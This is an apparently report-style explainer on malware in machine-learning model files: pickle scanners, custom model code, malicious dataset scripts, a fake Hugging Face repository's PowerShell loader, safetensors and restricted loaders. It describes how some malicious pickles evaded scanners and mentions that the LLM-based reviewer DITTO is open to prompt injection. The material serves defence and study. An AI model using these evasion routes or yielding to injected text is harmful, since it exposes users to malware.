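Real files are much longer than the "hello" example. The files in Qin and colleagues' test set took almost 3,000 steps to load on average. Reading every instruction would be tedious, but the list of different imports is usually short. Fickling, a free tool from Trail of Bits, can also translate a pickle into equivalent Python code without running it. Ohayon and colleagues used these translations to label the files in their own collection as harmless or malicious.

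### How Hugging Face scans model files

Hugging Face allows pickle files but scans them and attaches warnings. It describes this approach as a middle ground between banning the files and leaving users to deal with them.

Hugging Face scans every file that users upload. One of its scanners is ClamAV, an ordinary antivirus program, which Hugging Face says doesn't cover pickle exploits. For those, the site uses Picklescan, an open-source program that automates part of the manual inspection. Picklescan finds the functions that a pickle imports and compares them with a blocklist of dangerous ones. The site displays the imports next to the file and highlights any that look suspicious.

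Anyone can also run Picklescan on their own machine. PyPI's *Security scanner detecting Python Pickle files performing suspicious actions* gives an example in which Picklescan finds an import of eval in a model named "totally-harmless-model". The program exits with code 0 if it finds no malware, 1 if it finds some and 2 if the scan fails. A team that runs it automatically should reject files that return code 2 as well as code 1, because a failed scan doesn't show whether the file is safe.

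Hugging Face gives each scanned pickle one of three labels. Picklescan has a list of safe functions and a blocklist, so the "caution" label probably means that a file imports something on neither list. Qin and colleagues counted the labels on the 9,544 pickles in popular new repositories.

| Label | Files | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | 5,840 | 61% |
| Caution | 2,998 | 31% |
| Unsafe | 21 | 0.2% |
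| No valid result | 685 | 7% |

The researchers inspected all 21 "unsafe" files and found them harmless. Most were versions of YOLO that used getattr, which had also caused the false alarms that users noticed after the Ultralytics attack. The 685 files without a result were harmless too. The researchers did not report a similar inspection of the files labelled "safe" or "caution", so the count doesn't show how much malware those labels miss.

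Accepting only files labelled "safe" would mean rejecting 39% of these pickles. A user who rejected only "unsafe" files would lose very few, but would have gained nothing in this sample.

Several security companies also scan files on Hugging Face. Protect AI's scanner, Guardian, flags any file that can execute code, whatever the code is for. JFrog's scanner reads the code and tries to judge whether it is malicious, as Hugging Face's *Third-party scanner* explains. The two can therefore produce different results for the same file without either being wrong. By JFrog's own account, its approach eliminates 96% of the false positives from the site's other scanners.

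Since October 2025, Hugging Face has also shown results from VirusTotal, a service that combines many antivirus programs (VirusTotal, 2025). Cisco has agreed to scan every public file uploaded to the site. Adding scanners doesn't necessarily improve protection against malicious pickles much. When Ohayon and colleagues looked up the hashes of known malicious pickles on VirusTotal, fewer than 8% had been previously detected. ClamAV recognised fewer than 4%.

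Published counts of flagged models vary widely because of these different definitions. Protect AI's *4M Models Scanned* reports that by April 2025, Guardian had scanned 4.47 million versions of models in 1.41 million repositories and found 352,000 "unsafe/suspicious" issues in 51,700 models, or 3.7% of models if each had its own repository. But JFrog (2026) counted only 495 malicious models on Hugging Face in 2025, about one for every 2,800 of the 1.4 million new models published that year. JFrog's count better measures how much malware scanners have found, while Protect AI's shows how many models would need a closer look if any ability to run code counted as a danger.

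People can look up Guardian's findings in a public database, which rates models as safe, suspicious or unsafe. Palo Alto Networks' *Reporting New Threats* explains how to dispute a rating, which helps developers whose harmless models get warnings. Users still have to decide whether to trust a flagged file, and developers who download a model with a line of code may never see the warning on its page.

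### Two malicious models that the scanner missed

In February 2025 ReversingLabs reported finding two malicious models on Hugging Face that the site had not marked as unsafe. Each contained a reverse shell, a program that connects to the attacker's server and lets the attacker run commands on the victim's machine.

The pickles in both models were broken. Python runs a pickle's instructions in order as it reads them, and the malicious ones came first. Anyone who loaded the file would have seen an error when Python reached the damaged part, but the payload would already have run. Picklescan checked that a pickle was valid before looking for dangerous functions. The researchers tested it on a broken pickle they had made, which only created a small text file. Picklescan reported an error but no dangerous function, and loading the pickle still created the file.

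The models also used a compression format that PyTorch's standard loading function can't open. ReversingLabs thinks this is probably why Picklescan didn't flag them. The format also made the attack less practical, since a victim would have had to unpack the file some other way first. The researchers thought the models looked more like a test of the technique than a serious attempt to infect people, and neither imitated a popular model.

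ReversingLabs reported the models on 20 January 2025, and Hugging Face removed them within 24 hours. Hugging Face also changed Picklescan to detect dangerous functions in broken pickles.

The change seems to have worked. Ohayon and colleagues later tested an August 2025 version of Picklescan on five malicious files, four of them from this case, and it detected four. It presumably missed the fifth file, which they had chosen because Hugging Face's scanners had already missed it. That file's imports looked like those of a typical model made with scikit-learn, a popular machine-learning library, but loading it ran a system command.

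Picklescan needs frequent updates. The piwheels page *picklescan* lists 20 releases between 26 February 2025 and 2 March 2026, although some may not have fixed a way around the scanner.

### Why blocklists fail

A blocklist contains only functions that somebody has recognised as dangerous. A pickle can name any function in any package on the user's machine, and many ordinary functions can run a command or load more code. A complete blocklist would have to cover virtually every Python library, which is impossible, according to Trail of Bits' *Fickling’s new AI/ML pickle file scanner*.

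According to ReversingLabs, Checkmarx found functions that could run code but were not on Picklescan's list. In 2025, Trail of Bits uploaded a malicious pickle to a test repository, and the scanners on Hugging Face did not flag it. The pickle would have replaced the model with another one from the internet. Trail of Bits did not publish the name of the function the pickle used.

A longer list would also raise more false alarms. For example, listing getattr causes false alarms for YOLO models, but leaving it out may let attacks that use it go undetected. The function's name alone isn't enough to distinguish harmless uses from malicious ones.

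A scanner can also fail before it compares names. Machine-learning libraries accept many kinds of archives and compressed files, and each library finds the pickle inside in its own way. A scanner that searches differently may never find the pickle that the library will load. Qin and colleagues recreated seven such files from earlier research. Picklescan, Fickling and Protect AI's open-source scanner ModelScan failed to scan any of them.

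None of these seven failures produced a clean verdict, so a user who rejected all unscanned files would have been safe. But scanners also fail on harmless files. ModelScan could not scan about a fifth of the 1,051 files in Qin and colleagues' main test, so rejecting every unscanned file would have been inconvenient.

### Fickling, SafePickle and DITTO

Three newer approaches try to avoid the weaknesses of a blocklist. Fickling permits only approved functions, SafePickle learns from examples, and DITTO uses a language model to judge what a suspicious function is for. The table shows the error rates their developers measured. The rates aren't directly comparable because the developers tested on different files.

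| Tool | Test files | False positive rate | False negative rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fickling's allowlist | Public model files, and copies with added payloads | 1% | 0% |
| SafePickle | Held-out part of 727 files, 79 of them malicious | 3.1% | 12.5% |
| SafePickle | 337 files from another collection, 82 of them malicious | 39.2% | 7.0% |
| DITTO | 1,051 files, 92 of them malicious | 0.7% | 0% |

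**Fickling** has had an allowlist for machine-learning files since September 2025. Trail of Bits examined 3,000 pickles from the most downloaded repositories on Hugging Face and found that most used the same few imports. It approved an import only if it could not:

- run code or cause other code to run
- read or change the attributes of an object
- import other objects or reach ones that Python had already loaded
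- load another pickle

A developer can add one line of code to have Fickling check every import while a pickle loads and stop loading at the first one that isn't on its list of allowed imports. Checking during loading reduces the risk that the scanner and the loader will read the file differently.

Fickling's allowlist can block attacks that nobody has seen before, but it also blocks harmless models that need unusual functions. It excludes getattr, so Fickling would presumably reject many YOLO models. Users can add exceptions, but allowing getattr for every model would weaken the protection.

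Trail of Bits doesn't say how many files it tested. It made the malicious ones by inserting payloads into harmless files, so they may have been less varied than real attacks. Fickling did far worse in Qin and colleagues' test, flagging 99.5% of the harmless files. However, they probably tested its stricter default settings. The list they describe permits only a few built-in functions, such as set and bool, which doesn't match an allowlist built from thousands of model files.

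**SafePickle** calculates what percentage of a pickle's instructions are of each type, such as REDUCE or GLOBAL, and gives these percentages to a classifier trained on harmless and malicious files. It ignores the names of functions. The best classifier in the main test was a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees. It takes less than a thousandth of a second per file.

In that test, it caught 87.5% of the malicious files and cleared 96.9% of the harmless ones. These percentages would fit 14 of 16 malicious files and 126 of 130 harmless ones. If those were the counts, missing one more malicious file would have raised the false negative rate by about six percentage points.

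The classifier was much less reliable on files collected for PickleBall, a tool for loading pickles more safely. It caught 93.0% of the malicious files but wrongly flagged almost four in ten harmless ones. A company that used SafePickle on models unlike those it was trained on might get too many false alarms. SafePickle did detect all nine files that Ohayon and colleagues built to defeat other scanners, and all five of the malicious files from real incidents.

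SafePickle looks only at the types of instruction in a file, so it would give the "hello" file exactly the same score as a file with the same six instructions that ran a destructive command. For the same reason, its verdict doesn't identify which function a reviewer should investigate. Ohayon and colleagues leave open how well it would resist attackers who deliberately changed the mix of instructions.

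**DITTO** comes closest to what a human reviewer does. It works in four steps:

1. It starts the machine-learning library's own loading function, so that the library finds the pickle in its usual way, but intercepts the pickle before Python can run it.
2. It follows the instructions without carrying out any dangerous ones. Where the file would call a suspicious function, DITTO records the function and its arguments.
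3. It discards routine steps that involve only functions on PyTorch's list of safe ones. This cuts the average file from 2,995 steps to 404.
4. It gives the remaining steps to a language model, which explains what each suspicious function is for and judges whether the file is malicious.

For the malicious model that used eval, DITTO reduced 258 steps to two. An auditor could check those two by hand without having to trust the language model's verdict.

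Qin and colleagues ran DITTO three times on their test files. It found all 92 malicious files each time and wrongly flagged an average of seven of the 959 harmless ones. Picklescan also missed no malware in the files it could scan, but it flagged 28.7% of the harmless ones. ModelScan flagged only 4.9% of the harmless files but missed 8.4% of the malware.

The test files probably favoured DITTO, because many came from an earlier part of the same study that looked for weaknesses in existing scanners. They included the 21 harmless files that Hugging Face had labelled "unsafe" and two new attacks the researchers had devised. Picklescan's results varied greatly with the choice of files. Ohayon and colleagues found that it wrongly flagged about 7% of the harmless files in the PickleBall collection but all of those in their own. The 100% rate suggests that their harmless files were unusual or that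 something went wrong in the test.

DITTO's accuracy also depended heavily on the choice of language model. It normally uses DeepSeek V4 Flash. With Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, it made no mistakes. With GPT-4.1 nano, it raised only three false alarms but missed 24 of the 92 malicious files. Most of the missed files seem to have been demonstrations of an attack, such as files that run a command only to print a message. DITTO's instructions to the language model define anything a file does beyond loading its model as malicious, so these demonstrations count as malware by that standard.

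Like other language-model reviewers, DITTO is vulnerable to prompt injection. The researchers tried this once, and DITTO still detected the malicious command, but they acknowledge that a more sophisticated attempt might succeed.

DITTO takes 4.2 seconds per file, about 20 times as long as Picklescan. Checking all 9,544 pickles from the popular new repositories one after another would take about 11 hours. The input would cost about $38, at 28,000 tokens per file and DeepSeek's price of $0.14 per million tokens.

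The time people spend on false alarms matters more. If one pickle in 2,800 were malicious, as in JFrog's count of all models, DITTO would raise about 20 false alarms for each malicious file, and Picklescan about 800. The true ratios may be lower, because attackers favour pickle files. Ohayon and colleagues cite a finding that 95% of the malicious models observed on Hugging Face used them.

DITTO's reports should make these false alarms quicker to check. The researchers examined all 20 from the three runs. In 13 cases, the language model lacked the information needed to establish that the file was harmless. In the other seven, it described ordinary loading but still labelled the file malicious, so an auditor who read the explanation could have spotted the mistake.

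## Python code shipped with models

A reviewer can read the Python files that come with some models like any other source code, without having to decode a pickle first.

### Why some models need their own code

To use a model's weights, a computer needs a program that calculates with them. Most people load models from Hugging Face with the company's transformers library, which includes such programs for the model designs (architectures) it supports. Developers who invent a new architecture can publish its code in the model's repository so that users don't have to write it themselves.

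Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July 2026, has a new architecture. A copy of it on Hugging Face takes up 1.56 terabytes, nearly all of it weights in the safetensors format. The copy also includes several Python files. The loading instructions on Moonshot AI's page for the model turn on a setting called trust_remote_code, which lets these files run.

A model often needs custom code only until Hugging Face adds its architecture to the transformers library. The code in the Hugging Face guide to DeepSeek-R1, for example, now loads the model without the `trust_remote_code` setting. Users should then remove the setting from their own programs, because transformers may otherwise still run the repository's files instead of its own version of the code.

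### What trust_remote_code permits

The setting is off by default. Hugging Face's *Transformers documentation* tells users to turn it on only for repositories they trust and whose code they have read.

When the setting is on, transformers reads the names of Python files from the model's configuration, downloads the files and imports them. The code then runs with all the user's permissions, as a package's code does. A safe weight format doesn't prevent this, because the code is in separate files and runs before the library loads any weights.

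Not everyone who uses the setting understands this. Siddiq, Romel and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution in Machine Learning Model Hosting Ecosystems*, read about 600 online discussions among developers. Some thought the setting only let the library load information about the model, and others thought that choosing a particular version of a model also turned the setting on.

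The researchers also compared the protections on five model-sharing sites as of October 2025. Hugging Face was the only one with documented automatic scanning. Its "verified" badge confirms which organisation owns an account, not that anyone has audited the code. None of the five isolated custom code from the rest of the user's machine. Maintainers reviewed every contribution to OpenMMLab, a collection of vision models with only 16 repositories.

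### How to review a model's code

The reviewer needs only the small files. Setting `GIT_LFS_SKIP_SMUDGE=1` lets Git clone a repository without downloading the weights, and cloning doesn't run any of the code.

The reviewer first opens config.json, where the `auto_map` field lists the custom code. For example, the entry `"AutoModel": "modeling_example.ExampleModel"` makes transformers load the class ExampleModel from modeling_example.py. The tokenizer and image processor have their own configuration files, which can name more Python files. An entry can also point to code in a different repository by starting with that repository's name and two hyphens, and the reviewer has to read that code as well.

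Next, the reviewer reads the named files and any other files in the repository that they import. Siddiq and colleagues traced these connections automatically and found that 67,009 of 128,487 Python files could run during loading. Files that cannot run during loading can wait until later, provided nobody runs them by hand. The code may also import packages from PyPI, which need their own review.

Code outside any function or class runs as soon as Python imports the file, so it makes sense to read that first, then the code that sets up the model, and then the code that runs when someone uses it. A model's code is mostly arithmetic on large blocks of numbers. It rarely needs to read environment variables, start other programs or contact an unfamiliar server, so these operations stand out more than they would in a package like LiteLLM.

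The reviewer should also look for anything the code downloads later, such as another model or a script, because the owner of the download can change it after the review. In the repositories Siddiq and colleagues examined, Bandit, a tool that searches Python code for security weaknesses, flagged 3,803 downloads from Hugging Face as unsafe. Its rule flags downloads that don't specify an exact version.

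After the review, the user should pin the model to the exact version reviewed by giving its commit hash in the revision setting. Otherwise, transformers loads the newest version. Hugging Face's *Loading models* recommends a hash as extra protection, and BOINC AI's *Share a custom model*, a copy of an older Hugging Face guide, explains that the author might add malicious lines later. The setting also accepts a tag, but a tag is no safer here than it was for users of Trivy. Programs usually load the model and its tokenizer separately, so each needs the hash. If the code is in another repository, the user must set its version separately with code_revision.

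Pinning a model to a specific version protects the user if an attacker later takes over the author's account. It doesn't help if the user picks a malicious copy of a legitimate model, because the pinned version already contains the harmful code.

Before moving to a new version, the reviewer compares the Python and configuration files with those already reviewed. A one-line change in the configuration can make transformers load a different file. If only the weights have changed, there is no new code to read.

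### How much there is to read

Kimi K2.6, an earlier Moonshot model, comes with roughly 5,000 lines of Python to review. This is an estimate, because the Hugging Face listing shows five Python files, with 1,121 lines in total, but cuts off before the largest ones. Hugging Face's *Kimi K2.7 Code*, the page for the next version, lists four more files totaling about 162 kilobytes. A similar file by DeepSeek has 1,993 lines in 80 kilobytes, or about 41 bytes per line. At that rate, the four files add about 3,950 lines, assuming they changed little between versions.

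Reading the code at 150 lines an hour would take about 34 hours and cost $3,400. Skimming it at the speed ChromeOS expects of its auditors would take 25 minutes. Having GPT-5.6 Luna read it would cost about three cents, at the prices used in the estimate for LiteLLM's dependencies.

A reviewer may be able to skip some of this code. The largest file, modeling_deepseek.py, has about 1,900 lines and, judging by its name, comes from DeepSeek's published code. A reviewer could compare it with the original and read only Moonshot's changes. People also publish thousands of modified versions of popular models, and one review covers all the versions whose Python files have the same hashes as the originals.

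The transformers library is far larger. Hugging Face calls its repository "very large", and a million lines of Python is a reasonable assumption for a library with hundreds of architectures. Reading that much at 150 lines an hour would take over four staff-years, about 200 times as long as reading Kimi K2.6's code. But many developers work on transformers and could notice malicious code. A little-known model's code may have been read only by its author, so an hour spent reviewing it is probably more useful than an hour spent on transformers.

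### How many models come with code

Siddiq and colleagues found custom code in 36,697 of the 2,107,935 model repositories on Hugging Face, or 1.74%. They counted any repository with a "custom_code" tag or with file names that transformers or PyTorch's model collection normally uses for such code. Some of these models may work without the custom code. But custom code is probably more common among the models people use than among repositories overall, because prominent new models like Kimi K3 have it and many repositories get little use.

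The researchers ran four scanners on the code that could run when a model is loaded. Bandit, CodeQL and Semgrep look for weaknesses, while YARA looks for patterns typical of malware. The table shows the results for Hugging Face.

| Scanner | Repositories flagged | Most common finding (share of findings) |
|---|---|---|
| Bandit | 2,824 (7.7%) | "assert" statements, which stop the program if a condition is false (78%) |
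| YARA | 2,562 (7.0%) | Bytes resembling a file format for 3D graphics (83%) |
| CodeQL | 1,894 (5.2%) | Comparisons whose timing might reveal a secret (98%) |
| Semgrep | 1,691 (4.6%) | Use of the NumPy library inside PyTorch code (42%) |

Hardly any of these common findings would help someone looking for malware, but a few rarer ones are more useful. Semgrep found 494 uses of eval, which a reviewer could check first. YARA also matched patterns for detecting virtual machines, which malware uses to hide from researchers, but Siddiq and colleagues don't treat these matches as confirmed malware.

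They also tried ClamAV, Picklescan, ModelScan and a similar tool called ModelAudit, none of which found anything in the code that runs during loading. These tools mainly examine model files such as pickles, so a clean result from them is weak evidence that the Python files are safe. It is unknown how many of the 36,697 repositories are malicious.

### Dataset loading scripts and MalHug

Datasets on Hugging Face used to pose the same problem. A dataset in an unusual format could include a loading script, a Python file that downloaded the data and put it into a standard form. When a user called `load_dataset`, Hugging Face's datasets library ran the script without requiring the user's approval.

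Zhao, Hou and colleagues (2024), in *Models Are Codes*, searched for malware in these scripts and in model files. Their program, MalHug, worked in four steps:

1. It extracted each dataset's loading script and searched it for risky functions, such as those that run commands or contact servers.
2. It unpacked model files without loading them. It translated suspicious pickles into readable code, and did the same for Lambda layers, which can hold custom code in models made with the Keras library. In files from the TensorFlow library, it flagged operations that read or write files.
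3. It traced how data moved through the suspicious code, for example from an environment variable to a web request.
4. It searched for text patterns typical of malware, such as commands that open a reverse shell.

The financial technology company Ant Group ran MalHug for over three months on its own copy of Hugging Face, which held 705,991 models and 176,386 datasets. Researchers then reviewed the suspicious code by hand and confirmed 91 malicious models, of which 76 used pickle or a related format and 15 used Keras. Some were demonstrations by other researchers and did no direct harm.

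Only 6,578 of the datasets had loading scripts. Nine of those scripts were malicious, or about one in 730, compared with about one in 7,800 models. One of the nine stole passwords and cookies from the Chrome browser. Another collected details of the computer and its running programs and sent them to an outside server. Both were readable Python, so a user who opened either script could have seen what it did.

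MalHug did not examine the custom Python code that comes with models, so it would have missed a payload there. The function getattr accounted for 91% of the risky function uses it did find, and none of those getattr uses turned out to be malicious. The same function also causes false alarms for YOLO models. Zhao and colleagues could not measure how much malware MalHug missed because they had no complete set of known malware to test it against.

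Hugging Face restricted dataset loading scripts in stages. Around the end of 2023, it introduced a trust_remote_code setting, but at first the library still ran scripts and only warned users about them, according to *github huggingface/datasets 2.16.0*. For security reasons, the library later refused to run scripts unless the user turned the setting on, according to *Create a dataset loading script*. Hugging Face also switched off its online preview for datasets with scripts because people were abusing it, as staff wrote in *Dataset repo requires arbitrary Python code execution*.

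In July 2025, version 4.0 of the library removed support for scripts, along with the setting. This broke some existing projects. That month, a user reported on the library's bug tracker that an official tutorial had stopped working because its data still came with a script. Users who install an older version to load such a dataset lose the protection of version 4.0.

The usual way to replace a dataset's loading script is to convert the data to Parquet, a standard format for tables. In *Convert to parquet (loading scripts are no longer supported)*, Hugging Face employee davanstrien did this for a collection of art images and deleted the script. Custom model code is harder to remove, because a new architecture is a program and somebody has to add it to the library.

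### The fake Privacy Filter of May 2026

In April 2026, OpenAI released Privacy Filter, a model that finds and removes personal information in text. On 7 May, the security company HiddenLayer found malware in an imitation called Open-OSS/privacy-filter, which had topped Hugging Face's list of trending repositories. *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (HiddenLayer, 2026) describes the files in detail.

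The description copied OpenAI's almost word for word, except that it told users to run start.bat on Windows or loader.py on other systems. Comparing it with the description at openai/privacy-filter would have revealed this difference.

A reader who opened loader.py would first have seen what looked like a normal program for loading a model. It defined a class called DummyModel, created an artificial dataset and printed fake training results. Further down was a function named `_verify_checksum_integrity`. A function with that name should check that a file is undamaged, but this one:

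- turned off the check that a web server is genuine
- decoded a web address stored as Base64 text
- fetched a document from that address and took a command from it
- ran the command in PowerShell, a Windows command program, in a hidden window
- suppressed any error messages

This code should have alarmed anyone who read it, even though the malware was hosted elsewhere. The command downloaded another script, which downloaded a program that stole browser passwords, cryptocurrency wallets and other data. The attacker kept the command on a public text-sharing site and could change it without touching the repository, so pinning the revision would have kept loader.py the same but not the command it ran. The attack worked only on Windows.

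Leaving trust_remote_code off would not have protected the victims, because they started the program by hand. A review limited to the files that transformers loads could also have missed the program.

The repository received about 244,000 downloads and 667 likes in under 18 hours. HiddenLayer thinks these numbers were almost certainly inflated, and 657 of the accounts that liked it had names that looked automatically generated. The number of real victims is unknown. Hugging Face has since disabled the repository (The Hacker News, 2026).

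HiddenLayer found six more repositories with a nearly identical loader.py, all under one account. Most had names resembling those of well-known models, such as DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Their owner had uploaded them on 24 April, 13 days before HiddenLayer discovered the fake Privacy Filter. All six fetched their command from the same web address.

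## Loading models without running their code: safetensors and restricted loaders

Developers can avoid checking every model file for malware by using a loader that gives the file no way to run code. Someone still has to review the loader, but that review covers every file it opens. A model's author can publish the weights in a format that holds only numbers, such as safetensors. If the model is available only as a pickle, the user can open it with a restricted loader, which permits only a fixed set of operations.

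### What a safetensors file contains

Hugging Face introduced safetensors in 2022. A file has three parts, according to Docs.rs' *Crate safetensors*:

1. eight bytes that give the length of the header
2. the header, which lists each array of numbers in the model, with its name, number type, shape and position in the file
3. the numbers themselves

The header is in JSON, a common text format for structured data. For a file with a single array, it might be:

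`{"layer1": {"dtype": "F16", "shape": [16, 256], "data_offsets": [0, 8192]}}`

F16 numbers take two bytes each, so this array needs 16 × 256 × 2 = 8,192 bytes. The loader checks that the positions in the header span that many bytes, then gives the program those bytes as an array.

A pickle can name a function and have Python call it, but the safetensors format has no instruction for that. The loader treats names in the header only as labels. If an attacker named an array "os.system", the loader would return an array with that name and would not call the function.

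The drawback is that a safetensors file can't hold the program that calculates with the weights, so the user has to get that separately.

Safetensors files also load faster than pickles, and a program can read one array without loading the rest of the file, so developers have reasons besides security to use the format. Safetensors is now the default format for sharing models on Hugging Face, according to the company's *Safetensors is Joining the PyTorch Foundation* (2026).

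### The 2023 audit

A malicious file could still exploit a mistake in the loader. Hugging Face, the research group EleutherAI and the image-generation company Stability AI had the security company Trail of Bits review the safetensors library before making it their default (Dahlgren, Hussain and colleagues, 2023, *EleutherAI, Hugging Face Safetensors Library Security Assessment*). Two consultants each spent a week on the review in March 2023. They read the Rust code and the part that connects it to Python, looking mainly for memory errors and missing input checks. They also ran automated tools and wrote tests that saved random arrays, loaded them again and checked that nothing had changed.

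The safetensors auditors rated none of their ten findings as high severity. Three were medium, three low and three informational, and they could not determine the severity of the last. EleutherAI's *Audit shows that safetensors is safe and ready to become the default* notes that they found no critical flaw that would let a file run code. But they rated the library's handling of untrusted data as weak, and its behaviour on malicious files was largely untested.

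The most serious problem was that the loader did not check whether the arrays filled the whole file. An attacker could append a second file, such as a model in the Keras format, which can contain code. One program would then open the result as harmless safetensors weights and another as a Keras model. The consultants demonstrated this by making the PDF of their report double as a ZIP archive containing four such files. Hugging Face changed the loader to reject files with extra data at the end.

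Another finding was that loaders differ in how they handle headers that list the same name twice. Hugging Face's loader rejects them, but many JSON readers silently keep either the first entry or the last. Two programs could therefore load different weights from the same file, so a team might test one model and run another. Hugging Face clarified the format's documentation in response, which helps only if the developers of other loaders follow it. Dahlgren and colleagues recommended replacing JSON in the next version of the format, but the header still used JSON in 2026.

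By late April 2023 Hugging Face had resolved nine of the ten findings. The remaining finding was that the loader accepts empty arrays. Hugging Face had started rejecting these, but had to reverse the change because PyTorch and other libraries produce them in legitimate models.

The audit covered the source code of one early version. Most users install a compiled wheel from PyPI, and an attacker who took over the project's releases could add malware to the wheel, as happened to LiteLLM. The code also keeps changing. Hugging Face plans to load weights directly onto GPUs and support more number formats, and someone will have to review those additions.

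### One audit or thousands of files

Two person-weeks is about 80 hours, which would cost $8,000 at the $100 an hour assumed for LiteLLM's dependencies. A specialist firm probably charges more. The same 80 hours would give reviewers 30 seconds for each of the 9,544 pickles that Qin and colleagues found in popular new repositories. Spending ten minutes on each file would take almost 1,600 hours and cost about $159,000, just for repositories created within a single year.

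Automated scanning is much cheaper than either, at about $38 for DITTO to check the same pickles. But a scanner has to check every new file and sometimes misclassifies one. Safetensors avoids both problems because its files contain no instructions to check.

### Weights-only loading in PyTorch

Since version 1.13, PyTorch has had a restricted loader for its pickle files. A program turns it on by passing `weights_only=True` to `torch.load`. PyTorch then reads the pickle with its own unpickler instead of Python's. PyTorch's unpickler imports nothing and performs only the operations needed to rebuild plain weights.

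PyTorch's *Add `weights_only` option to `torch.load`* lists the types originally permitted, which were basic ones such as numbers, text, lists and dictionaries, along with PyTorch's own types for arrays and parameters. If a file uses any other type, loading stops with an error.

At first the option was off by default, so it protected only people who knew about it. In version 2.4, PyTorch began warning that this would change, and in version 2.6, released in January 2025, it made restricted loading the default. PyTorch developer mikaylagawarecki announced the change in *BC-Breaking Change*, citing a ByteDance intern who attacked the company's training runs by putting malicious code into saved models.

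Some harmless models need functions that aren't on the loader's list of permitted functions. PyTorch's *Serialization semantics* describes a command that lists these functions without loading the file, although it can miss some. The user can then permit the ones they trust, which usually means judging a few functions per library rather than every file. Library developers can also make these decisions for their users. NVIDIA, for example, supplies a list of safe types with Megatron-Core, its library for training large models.

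Turning the restriction off is easier, and the error message lists this option first, with a warning to use it only for trusted files. The developers of flair, a library for analysing text, turned it off in flair's loading function because its models need functions that PyTorch doesn't permit. People who load a flair model therefore lose the protection without choosing to. A team can prevent this by setting `TORCH_FORCE_WEIGHTS_ONLY_LOAD=1`, which overrides the library's setting, but flair's models will then fail to load.

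### Flaws in the restricted loader

Ji'an Zhou has found two serious flaws in weights-only loading. The first, made public in April 2025, let a malicious file run code even with the restriction on. It affected all PyTorch versions before 2.6.0, according to GitHub Advisory Database's *PyTorch* (2025). The flaw seems to have arisen because PyTorch passed files in TorchScript, another of its formats, to a separate loader without the same limits.

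Until then, PyTorch's security page had described the option as safe, and other projects relied on it. The developers of vLLM, a program for running language models, had turned it on to fix a vulnerability in vLLM. Averlon's *CVE-2025-24357* reproduces their later warning that this fix did not work with older versions of PyTorch.

The second flaw became public in January 2026. The loader applied an instruction meant for dictionaries to other kinds of objects, and it did not check that an array's stated size matched the data in the file. A malicious file could use these mistakes to corrupt the program's memory and possibly run code (GitHub Advisory Database, *PyTorch Vulnerable to Remote Code Execution via Untrusted Checkpoint Files*, 2026). PyTorch fixed the flaw in version 2.10.0. Anyone who had upgraded only to 2.6.0 to fix the first flaw was still exposed to the second. Debian's *CVE-2026-24747*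 lists PyTorch 1.13.1 and 2.6.0, packaged in two Debian releases, as vulnerable.

One update to the loader protects against every file that exploits such a flaw, whereas a user who relies on reviewing files would have to recognise each of those files. But the user has to install the update, which conflicts with the advice to pin versions and wait before upgrading. PyTorch also warns that further memory errors are possible and that a file can still crash the program.

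### PickleBall: a list for each library

Weights-only loading starts with the same list of permitted functions for every model. Kellas, Li and colleagues (2025), in *PICKLEBALL*, instead derive a separate list for each library from its source code. Their tool, PickleBall, works as follows:

1. It starts with the class that the library uses for its models.
2. If the class names a function for rebuilding its objects, PickleBall permits that function and notes the types of its arguments. Otherwise, it permits the class itself and notes its subclasses and the types of data it stores.
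3. It repeats this for each type it has noted until there are none left.
4. When a user loads a model, a replacement for Python's pickle module enforces the resulting policy. The policy has one list of what the file may import and a much shorter list of what it may call.

For flair, the policy permits 1,186 imports and 62 calls. The flair models the researchers tested used only 34 imports and six calls, so the policy is broader than it needs to be.

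PickleBall's list of allowed imports can also be too narrow, for instance if a developer attached a training record to the model after creating it. When a file tries to import something outside the list, PickleBall therefore inserts a placeholder and stops the program only if the placeholder is used. Twelve flair models loaded successfully this way.

PickleBall took a median of 14 seconds to create a policy, and it needs a new one only when the library changes. Enforcing the policy added less than half a millisecond to the median loading time.

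Kellas and colleagues tested PickleBall on 84 malicious models and 252 harmless models from 16 libraries. Of the malicious models, 82 came from Hugging Face, and the researchers built the other two to evade scanners. The table compares PickleBall with PyTorch's restricted loader and two scanners, ModelScan and ModelTracer. ModelScan searches the model file for functions on a blocklist, while ModelTracer loads the file and monitors what it does.

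| Tool | Harmless models blocked or flagged | Malicious models missed |
|---|---|---|
| PickleBall | 20.2% | 0% |
| Weights-only loading | 37.7% | 0% |
| ModelScan | 6.3% | 10.7% |
| ModelTracer | 0% | 47.6% |

PickleBall blocked all the malicious models and loaded 79.8% of the harmless ones. ModelTracer did badly at detecting malware, partly because it did not treat reading or writing files as suspicious.

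The results for the two restricted loaders depend heavily on the library. Weights-only loading loaded every harmless model from 12 of the 16 libraries, but none of the 95 from the other four: flair, the audio library PyAnnote and two generations of YOLO. PickleBall loaded 46 of those 95. Of its 51 failures overall, 44 were YOLO models, whose files refer to the library's code by inconsistent names. It looks like a developer could fix this.

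The comparison is slightly unfair to PickleBall because models loaded with it also had to produce the same output as they did without restrictions, whereas models under weights-only loading only had to load. Two speech models loaded under PickleBall but failed afterwards, when they tried to open a second pickle.

Ohayon and colleagues, who developed the scanner SafePickle, object that PickleBall needs a policy for every library and is complicated to set up. This is a fair criticism of the present version, since Kellas and colleagues had to edit the source of five of the 16 libraries before PickleBall could analyse them, changing roughly 10 to 100 lines in each. They suggest that library developers could generate policies and publish them with each release, which would remove most of the work for users. PickleBall derives its policies from source code, and Kellas and colleagues used models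 known to be harmless only to test them. Ohayon and colleagues mistakenly write that PickleBall depends on such models.

In their own comparison on the PickleBall collection, Ohayon and colleagues report an F1 score of 81.2% for SafePickle and 76.1% for PickleBall. However, the error rates they give for SafePickle on that collection would produce a score of about 59%. The higher score may come from a different version of the classifier. F1 also does not distinguish between a tool that blocks too many harmless models and one that lets malware through, and PickleBall let no malware through in its developers' test.

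An attacker might still be able to do harm by combining functions that the policy permits. Kellas and colleagues know of no such attack, but they have not ruled it out.

### How many models still need pickle

In March 2025 Kellas and colleagues examined 16,661 Hugging Face repositories with at least 1,000 downloads a month. About 45% contained a pickle model, and 21% had models only in pickle format, including 29 of the 100 most downloaded. New models seem to use pickle much less, since the share was 9.3% in the newer repositories Qin and colleagues examined.

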